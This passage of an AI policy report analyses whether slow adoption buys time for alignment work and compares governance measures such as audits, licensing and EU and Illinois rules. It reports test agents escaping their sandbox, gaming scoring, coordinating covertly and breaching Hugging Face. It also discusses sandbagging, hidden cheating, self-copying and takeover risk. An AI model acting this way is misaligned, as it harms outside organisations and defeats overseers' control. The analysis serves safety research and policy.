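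The layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each misses 20% of dangerous events and the failures are independent, all four miss only 0.16%. If the same trick defeats every layer, all four together still miss 20%. This is a serious concern when many agents run on copies of one model, because the copies would share blind spots. If copies also served as the monitors, they could miss the same problems, even though Tomašev and colleagues count such copies as an advantage because they may reduce misalignment within a group. Drexler's plan for independent critics also has this weakness, so funders should insist that at least some monitors run on models from a different developer.

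### A check for planners

A planner can start by checking whether the limits on a real deployment hold. The task should have an end and a fixed budget. The system should be unable to extend its own permissions or start other agents without approval, and a named person should be able to stop everything it has delegated. A system that meets all these conditions is roughly a service in Drexler's sense. The table applies the result to common alignment tasks.

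| Alignment task | What to do in a services world | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specify complete human values for one all-purpose agent | Drop, while the limits hold | Each service needs only the aims and constraints of its own task |
| Keep an agent's goals stable while it rewrites itself | Drop, while developers control each new version | Services do not modify themselves |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Change | Groups need tests as well as individual models |
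| Make shutdown reliable | Change | Delegated work must stop too |
| Detect deception and collusion | Change | Evidence may be spread across several companies' logs |
| Make a model follow instructions and report honestly | Keep | A flaw in one widely used model affects every service built on it |
| Resist malicious prompts | Keep | Other agents become an additional source of attacks |
| Understand a model's internal workings | Keep | Opaque models still do the work inside each service |

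"Drop" applies only to the portfolio for a world of AI services. A funder who thinks general agents might come first should still fund some of the work marked "drop". Drexler himself expects someone to build such agents, which is a reason not to cut that work entirely.

The need for alignment work can also change without a new model. Suppose an insurer uses AI to read claims, estimate repair costs and pay up to a fixed limit. This passes the check. The insurer then tells the same system to reduce losses over the next five years, and lets it hire other agents and revise its own procedures. The task no longer has a clear end, and perhaps nobody knows how to stop every part of the system. The insurer now needs testing and shutdown methods that work for a network of agents, and the dropped work on long-term goals becomes relevant again.

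## Estimating how much time slow diffusion gives alignment work

If a laboratory built a general agent while most firms were still learning to use chatbots, alignment researchers could study the agent itself before the economy depended on it. How much this would help depends on how many of the agent's dangers would arise only after wide adoption.

### The hopeful argument

The argument that slow adoption buys time has five steps:

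1. A general agent exists, at first only in a laboratory.
2. Firms and public bodies take years to adopt it.
3. During those years, few vital systems depend on it.
4. Its flaws show up in limited use, while the damage is still small.
5. Researchers study the real system and correct the flaws before much is at stake.

The most important premise is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, quoted by the AI Futures Project, that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's impacts. If they are right, slow deployment delays nearly all of the risks.

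The last step has merit. Researchers today have to guess from weaker models how a general agent would behave, and a few years of studying an actual one might teach them more than a decade of guessing. The third step is weak because an agent can damage a system that does not depend on it. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its records to an agent that breaks in from outside.

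### Dangers that do not wait for customers

Developers can use a model internally as soon as it is trained, without waiting for customers to adopt it. The Indian Express reports that METR's study of Anthropic found three unreleased models, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Staff were already using Anthropic's most capable internal model in their research.

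Anthropic also claims, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic harm is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. The claim covers misalignment that Anthropic already knows about and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. One threat it considers is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately works below its ability across many tasks. A model that did this to safety research could weaken the work that slow adoption is supposed to make time for.

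The table sorts some dangers from a misaligned agent by what has to happen first.

| What the agent might do | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the training or testing of its successor | The developer uses it for research | No |
| Do safety research badly on purpose | The developer uses it for research | No |
| Attack an outside organisation during a test | The developer tests it | No |
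| Copy itself to computers outside the laboratory | The developer runs it with some network access | No |
| Turn weapons against their owners | One armed force adopts it | Only if that force is slow |
| Disrupt thousands of firms at once | Much of the economy depends on it | Yes |

Average adoption figures are little help in judging the fifth danger, because it requires only one adopter. The AI Futures Project expects governments and armed forces to be among the first adopters.

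Suppose, for illustration, that adoption takes ten years instead of two, and that a quarter of all misalignment risk depends on wide deployment. Alignment work then has eight more years to address that quarter, but no extra time for the other three quarters. The average gain of two years is misleading because it describes neither part of the risk.

Researchers could still reduce the internal risk that comes in later years, but they could do so whether customers adopted the agent quickly or slowly.

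### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) summarises what investigators found. According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some went ahead even though they recognised that their actions were unethical. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and METR thought the attack probably grew out of their efforts to game the test's scoring.

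OpenAI says the agents first opened unauthorised channels in May. The company noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted that their models broke into outside organisations' systems during security testing, according to Torreggiani and colleagues. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations and evaluations dating back to April. The Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June. Researchers also traced over 16,000 hits on a UN Trade and Development data site between April and June to OpenAI agents.

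These incidents partly support the hopeful argument, since the flaws showed up early and the damage was limited. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told reporters in October that the incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He added that much more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible harm.

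But the fourth step of the argument also requires someone to notice the flaws in time. OpenAI took about two months to notice, and the victim noticed first. Two months would be long enough for a more capable agent to tamper with its successor. The victims' own decisions about adopting AI didn't protect them either, since the agents reached Hugging Face from a developer's test.

### Bad engineering or the agents' own aims

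Some observers think the incidents reveal little about what AI systems want. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who disclaim any special expertise in AI, argue that the Hugging Face agents used tactics they had learned in training, which rewarded cheating when it went unnoticed. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products. The writers compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails.

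Anthropic at first said much the same about its own cases, telling Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Christiano and the Breakthrough Journal article explain the behaviour in similar ways: training produces models that pursue high scores, and it rewards cheating that goes undetected. Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. The two accounts differ mostly on the consequences. The article describes a tool with bad habits that sensible safeguards can contain, while Christiano thinks the same habits in a far more capable system could lead to an attempt to take control. In both accounts, training can give a model aims its developers did not intend,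 even if the model has no feelings or will of its own.

The engineering explanation affects how much time the repairs need. A company can secure a test environment in weeks or months. Training a model that does not look for ways to cheat may take far longer, and nobody has shown how to do it reliably.

The Breakthrough writers also point out that every high-profile incident involved models under test, and that they know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. This is reassuring for customers, but it weakens the argument that slow adoption gives alignment work more time, because the problems are occurring inside laboratories, where slow adoption does not delay them.

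### AI's share of AI research

Internal use matters even more if the agent helps build its successor, because the next, more dangerous system then arrives sooner. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI uses a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's next goal is an automated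 AI researcher by March 2028. The two companies' figures can't be compared, and neither shows how much faster research is going.

METR tried to measure the speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimates from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

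Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model believed AI made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between that estimate and a doubling of progress suggests either that people overrate the help they get or that other parts of the work, such as waiting for computing power, have become the bottleneck. METR, however, saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

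Until recently, sceptics could fairly say that nobody had found a sustained doubling. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

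On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Under its policy, the threshold is met when models improve in one year as much as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in a system card that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

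The sceptics therefore still have a case, though a weaker one than in August. The faster trend is only about a year old and covers one company's models on tasks that computers can easily score. Outsiders also cannot examine the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision, because the company redacted them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

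If the pace of AI progress really has doubled and stays at that level, a capability that was four years away at the old pace is now two years away. Unless AI also speeds up their work, alignment researchers lose two years of preparation, even if the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly.

### Whether control can replace solved alignment

Researchers might need less time if people could keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is possible, arguing in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work.

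Narayanan and Kapoor have ordinary methods in mind. Auditors would check a system before deployment and periodically afterwards. Monitors would watch it in use and call in a person when it departed from expected behaviour. Each system would get only the access its job required, a standard principle of computer security. They consider it a fuzzy and unrealistic goal to guarantee that a superintelligent system shares human values, and think safety research has done much better at making accidents less likely. They also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

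The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while systems are close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it argues that AI will not stay that limited.

The AI Futures Project explains the problem by contrasting computer security with espionage. A company defending itself against ordinary criminals can assume that its spam filter is not working against it, that its enemies have limited resources, and that the police will continue to exist. An intelligence agency cannot assume its own staff are loyal, so it puts a great deal of effort into checking. The AI Futures Project thinks none of the company's assumptions would hold against a superintelligent adversary.

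OpenAI's failure in July poses a problem for both sides. The agents were not superintelligent, and the controls that failed were of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so knowing the right methods is evidently not enough to control today's agents. But OpenAI had switched off some standard safeguards and secured the test badly, so the failure does not show that control cannot work. It does suggest that competing laboratories may not apply controls properly, and the hopeful argument depends on their doing so from the first day of internal use.

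### Christiano's lectures

Christiano gave the most alarming recent estimate in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train chatbots, and until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He spoke for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

In the first lecture, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one individual trying to stop the US military. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance at something like a coin flip. He expects them to go more slowly, making the real chance lower but still "exceptionally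 high".

Christiano has no mathematical model behind these numbers and says that any figure is a subjective opinion. His estimates have also changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to a Gizmodo passage cited in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers moved as fast as they could. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three without a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November figures in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

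Several developments changed Christiano's mind. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He thinks AI achieved more in mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He admits that machine learning is "messier" and needs more computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also cites METR's findings at Anthropic. He now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier. Because he draws on METR's findings, his estimate and METR's report are not wholly separate evidence.

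Much depends on whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face would escalate if the agents were far more capable. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. Mowshowitz shares most of his worries but lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the agents might stop once they got their high score, or people might notice in time to reverse the damage.

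Slow adoption would help little on Christiano's three-year timetable, because most large organisations take longer than that to rebuild themselves around a new technology. It might remove some of an AI system's options. Christiano lists drones and robots among the advantages AI could have over people, and an economy with few robots has fewer for an AI system to seize. But hacking and persuasion don't depend on robots already being in use.

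He does not expect alignment research to be quick either. The Alignment Research Center's work is a backup plan in case today's methods fail, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

### Slow adoption compared with deliberate slowing

Laboratories and governments can also gain time by slowing development itself. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up. He has spoken of gaining an extra year or two. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

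The pauses so far have been much shorter. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Two of the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic finished training between August and October. A pause of a few weeks also recovers little time if the pace of progress has doubled, because each year then brings as much progress as two years did before.

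OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a release protects the public from that model, but it isn't the same as slowing down, and if the company keeps using the model internally, the danger from that use remains.

We can extend the earlier illustration to compare the time gained from slow diffusion and from a deliberate slowdown. We assume 100 units of misalignment risk, 75 from internal use and 25 from wide deployment. We also assume that, starting from the date the agent would exist without a slowdown, research removes 10% of the remaining risk in each part every year until that danger begins. A deliberate slowdown delays both dangers equally.

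| Scenario | Internal risk left | Deployment risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes 2 years | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| Adoption takes 10 years | 75 | 9 | 84 |
| Adoption takes 2 years, after a 1-year slowdown | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| Adoption takes 2 years, after a 2-year slowdown | 61 | 16 | 77 |

With these numbers, eight more years of slow adoption are worth about as much as 15 months of deliberate slowing. If half the risk required wide deployment, they would be worth nearly three years of it. The share of risk that requires wide deployment therefore matters more than the exact speed of adoption, and is more worth debating.

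The calculation assumes that researchers learn as much before the agent exists as they do afterwards. This assumption favours deliberate slowing, because researchers would probably learn faster with a real agent to study. But however fast they learned, slow adoption could remove at most the quarter of the risk that it delays.

Unlike slow adoption, a slowdown in development also depends on people agreeing to it. Anthropic has dropped its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Christiano particularly worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful model and then held it back, a rival state might steal it, leaving the laboratory in a close race with someone less careful. He wants developers to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when stopping will matter more.

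A government could slow AI development to gain time for alignment work and still face rapid economic change, including mass unemployment within a decade. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal for a slowdown negotiated between the United States and China. Even under that plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

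### How slow adoption can make things worse

If a model stayed inside a laboratory for two years, researchers would have more time but a narrower view of how it behaves. A few thousand employees, most of them doing similar work, would not put the model into the unforeseen situations that millions of customers would, so they would find fewer of its flaws. Testing may not reveal the rest. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find.

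Outsiders would also see less of the progress. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A government that watched products and employment figures might conclude that it had plenty of time when little was left.

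Politicians rarely act on a danger that voters cannot see. Zinner found Anthropic's threshold decision only in the amendment to the prospectus, with no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. If the economy looked ordinary, few people would think to ask about the decision. Even visible harm doesn't guarantee action. Torreggiani and colleagues note that steam boilers still exploded frequently in the early 1900s, long after the danger was well known.

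Slow adoption can also become an excuse to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if their scenario comes about, people will then be better able to prepare for whatever follows. The AI Futures Project replies that people regret waiting even when a problem takes decades to arrive, citing antibiotic resistance.

Slow diffusion could eventually slow AI development too, because laboratories pay for computing power partly with customer revenue. That would delay the internal dangers along with the rest. But investors can cover the gap for years if they expect a general agent to repay them, and a laboratory short of revenue might put more of its computing power into building one.

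## Choosing governance measures that work in both orderings

Governments can avoid relying on one ordering by looking for robust measures. These do acceptably well under every ordering taken seriously, even if they are not the best choice under any.

### Scoring measures against different futures

A planner can search for robust measures in four steps:

1. List the candidate measures, including the option of doing nothing new.
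2. Score each measure under each ordering by how much harm it would prevent or cause.
3. Mark the measures that help under one ordering and do harm under the other.
4. Adopt the measures that do well under both. Redesign the marked ones, or hold them back until the order is clearer.

*AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), does something similar for European policy. It cuts a list of over forty options to twenty by judging how each would perform in five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows while existing AI spreads. In Big AI, a few firms dominate and specialised agents transform industries. Arms Race centres on rivalry between the United States and China. Diplomacy centres on cooperation after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. In Takeoff, AI automates its own improvement.

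Working independently, seven CFG staff members rated each option's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or would backfire. They also recorded their confidence in recommending each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty options that seemed strongest across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

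The final twenty include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and funding basic safety research. They also include a single European capital market, which CFG rates as very urgent but difficult and politically unpromising.

This method makes evaluators think about how each option could backfire, which a simple vote would not. But seven colleagues probably share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven outsiders would be. An option that two of them thought dangerous would not have been flagged. CFG gives no numerical scale for robustness, so nobody else can reproduce the most important part of the ranking. Its summary and conclusion each list six "very urgent" options, but only four appear in both.

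CFG looked for options that strengthen Europe's position. A larger capital market might do that in all five scenarios and still speed up dangerous AI development, so a funder concerned with safety would have to score it again.

Scoring options one at a time also ignores how they depend on each other. CFG admits that its scores have this limitation, yet it warns readers not to pick and choose from the twenty options because missing parts undermine the whole. A measure that helps only in Takeoff would also fail a test of performance across scenarios, even though it might form a very robust package with one that helps only in Plateau.

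The scenarios are the biggest weakness for the question of order. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. Staff discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The nine questions mix AI capabilities with geopolitics, such as whether at least 20 countries and regions have signed a binding safety agreement. None covers how far AI has spread. CFG left out rapid uptake, which it defined as more than a billion weekly users. It considered uptake mostly a consequence of other factors, including capability, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

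The Big AI scenario most closely matches transformation-first, and the Takeoff scenario most closely matches general-agent-first. But Big AI also has a few dominant firms, so if a measure worked well there and badly in Takeoff, nobody could tell whether the order or the market structure was responsible. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, even though states could race to build narrow military tools.

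Anyone testing whether the order affects how well a measure works should compare scenarios that differ only in order. Combining the two orderings with good or bad relations between the United States and China would make four scenarios, few enough to score by hand. Policy analysts also use computers to generate thousands of scenarios and search for the conditions under which a measure fails. This makes them less likely to miss such conditions, though the results still depend on the model's assumptions.

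### Measures that rival forecasters accept

Another way to find robust measures is to ask people who expect different futures which ones they would all support. In their joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors endorsed several policies despite disagreeing about what advanced AI will do. The table lists the main ones and why each would help under either ordering. Not all of these reasons were given by the five.

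| Shared measure | If transformation comes first | If general agents come first |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to disclose their safety measures and undergo independent audits | Outsiders can check safeguards against misuse | Outsiders learn about a model before its release |
| Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers | Staff can expose secret surveillance work | Staff may be the only witnesses to dangerous internal use |
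| Build technical expertise in government | Officials can organise defences that AI companies cannot supply | Officials can understand a warning and act on it quickly |
| Keep current AI from controlling critical systems by itself | Fewer automated failures can spread | A misaligned agent starts with less power |
| Watch for and prevent a secret intelligence explosion | The cost is small if none happens | Other people have a chance to intervene |

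The two camps' shared rule against AI control of critical systems applies only to current AI. They disagree about the reasons for it, including how long people could control AI without solving alignment. *AI 2027* also says people might one day hand important decisions to AI systems, once those systems are rigorously proven safe.

Legal scholars call this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. Such an agreement makes sense when people have to act and the underlying dispute will not end soon, which fairly describes the argument over the order of AI development.

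The agreement can break down when circumstances change. Both camps want independent audits, for example, but their essay does not settle what should happen if an auditor finds a model unsafe. The *AI 2027* camp might want to stop training, while Narayanan and Kapoor might think restricting deployment is enough. Agreement can also be too vague to guide anyone. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that humanity needs an ecosystem in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it. Few people would object, but a legislature could not use this to decide whether to license AI developers.

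The five authors also do not represent everyone in the debate, since none of them wants to ban advanced AI outright or leave it unregulated. Their list is evidence that the measures are robust across two forecasts, but not that they have broad political support.

### Comparing packages by regret

Budgets and bills usually contain several measures, so planners should compare whole packages. Suppose a government can choose a package aimed at misuse and concentrated power, one aimed at alignment, or a mixed one. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers mean the package prevents more harm. Regret is the difference between a package's payoff and the best payoff available under the same ordering.

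| Package | Payoff, transformation-first | Payoff, general-agent-first | Regret, transformation-first | Regret, general-agent-first | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and power | 8 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Alignment | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mixed package is never the best choice in hindsight, but its worst-case regret is by far the smallest. A government that cannot estimate the odds at all could choose it for that reason.

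If the government can estimate *p*, the probability of transformation-first, it can also compare expected payoffs:

- Misuse and power: 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p*
- Alignment: 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 − 6*p*
- Mixed: 6*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − *p*

The mixed package beats alignment when *p* is above 0.4, and beats misuse and power when *p* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. An official who puts *p* at 45% and one who puts it at 65% can therefore choose the same package without settling their disagreement.

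The two tests can lead to different choices because worst regret doesn't depend on probability. An ordering with a 1% chance counts as much as one with a 99% chance. If *p* were 0.9, the misuse-and-power package would have an expected payoff of 7.4, against 6.1 for the mixed one, and it would be hard to justify giving up 1.3 in expected payoff to limit the worst regret.

Small scoring errors also matter. If the mixed package's payoff under general-agent-first were 5 instead of 7, it would still have the smallest worst-case regret, but the best expected payoff only for *p* between about 0.57 and 0.6. Officials should rerun the comparison with pessimistic scores before relying on it.

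A mixed package is not necessarily robust. If payoffs rose in proportion to spending, a government could spend half its money on each specialised package and get 5.5 under either ordering. The mixed package in the table does better because some of its measures, such as audits, work under both. If its payoffs were only 4 and 5, it would still have the smallest worst regret of the three packages, but splitting the money would be better under both orderings.

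### Measures that help in one ordering and harm in the other

The shared list avoids the hardest choices. Four widely discussed measures would probably get a mark in the third step of the procedure.

Open-weight models are attractive if AI transforms the economy through many services. Small firms and poorer countries can adapt them, and no supplier can cut off a government that runs its own copy. Releasing a general agent's weights would be much more dangerous, because nobody could switch off every copy. CFG's scenarios are a poor test of restrictions on open models because CFG deliberately left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It wanted to concentrate on the cases most relevant to policy, and did not mean that such futures were unlikely. But planners who test restrictions only on futures with large-scale misuse will overrate them.

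Deciding model by model is safer than a permanent rule for or against openness. Governments could ask for an open release to be delayed when tests show a dangerous capability that existing open models lack, and end the delay when defences are ready. CFG also wants research on making open models harder to misuse, which would reduce the pressure for restrictions. This is difficult because people who have a model's weights can retrain it to remove safeguards.

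A central AGI project would bring a country's or alliance's most advanced AI development into one organisation. If general agents are close, this could end a race between laboratories and make security and inspection easier, but it would also make an AI-enabled coup easier by giving the project's leaders exclusive access to its systems. If economic transformation comes first, there may be no general agent to contain, and the project would mainly put the economy's most important supplier under one authority.

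Governments could coordinate without merging the laboratories. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Existing companies would continue to train models there, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. The resulting AI would be available to everyone.

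Plan A spreads power more widely than a single project would, although two governments would still control the limit. It needs monitoring technology that would take another year or two to develop, and an American government that makes only good choices, which the AI Futures Project deliberately assumes. The agreement could collapse, as arms control treaties have. Either country might use its hidden chips to build a dangerous military AI, though the group estimates that this would take more than a decade. If AI stayed narrow until the 2040s, the world would have put most of its advanced chips under inspection for little benefit. Alexander accepts that the plan would hardly matter in that case.

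CFG prefers a smaller institution, a "CERN for AI" modelled on Europe's physics laboratory. Several governments would run it jointly to do research on trustworthy AI that companies neglect. Because it would exist alongside private developers, it carries less danger of concentrated power, but it would not stop them from racing each other. CFG considers it useful even in Plateau. The main risk is its cost, because CFG says a small or scattered effort would have negligible influence.

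Licensing would require developers to get permission before they train or use certain models. If general agents come first, a licence can apply before a model starts work inside the laboratory, which a rule on products cannot do. If transformation comes first, licences could protect large incumbents from new competitors while failing to cover dangerous specialised tools that need little computing power. Registration is a less burdensome first step that gives the government a list of developers and someone to contact in an emergency. Legislators could later turn it into a licensing requirement.

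The case for faster AI adoption differs less clearly between the two orderings. The Asterisk article records agreement that diffusion is generally good, partly because it teaches people about AI's weaknesses and helps defenders use it, but opposes pushing AI into everything as fast as possible. Faster adoption also speeds up job losses under transformation-first and, under general-agent-first, makes more of the economy depend on systems that may be misaligned.

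Governments can encourage AI adoption where mistakes are easy to reverse and restrict it elsewhere. This distinction also helps with a conflict between two measures that both seem to work in either ordering. CFG wants AI-powered cyber defence across critical infrastructure because human defenders are too slow, but the Asterisk article opposes autonomous AI control of critical systems. An AI defender could be allowed to detect intruders and briefly isolate a computer, but not to shut down a power station or change its own permissions.

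### Rules on uses and rules on models

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates both uses and models. Its rules on high-risk uses cover, for example, AI used to choose job applicants and AI in medical devices. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Rules on uses fit a world in which narrow tools and services are transforming the economy, while rules on models are better suited to general agents.

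The EU has postponed most of its main duties for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Members of the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

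The rules on general-purpose models kept their timetable. The European Commission's AI Office was due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). These rules were easier to start on time because one office supervises a small number of developers, while rules on uses need standards for many products and competent authorities in 27 countries. However, relying on one office means that enforcement fails if that office fails. The Parliament and Council seem to recognise this danger, at least in part, since they call for the office to have enough permanent technical staff.

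The Omnibus also extends the AI Office's authority from models to some of the systems built on them. The AI Office generally supervises both a model and a hiring tool that runs on it if the same corporate group makes them, but a national authority supervises the tool if an unrelated company builds it. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. In a world of AI services, most tools might come from companies that do not make their own models, so national authorities, which are running late, would do much of the supervision.

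Illinois has focused on models. In July 2026 it became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires an anonymous channel through which employees can report concerns, with monthly updates on what happens to their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028.

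The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also assess dangers from internal use and normally send the state a summary every three months. The duties on internal use matter most if general agents come first. These details come from the engrossed text, an earlier version of the bill that may differ from the signed law.

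The auditor has access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive payment that depends on the result. But the developer writes its own framework and danger thresholds, and the auditor mainly checks whether it has followed them, so a company with weak rules could pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is only 0.6% of the revenue at which the main duties begin.

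The bill also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That excludes most gradual structural harm. The bill exempts lawful activity by the federal government too, so it would do little about a government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means.

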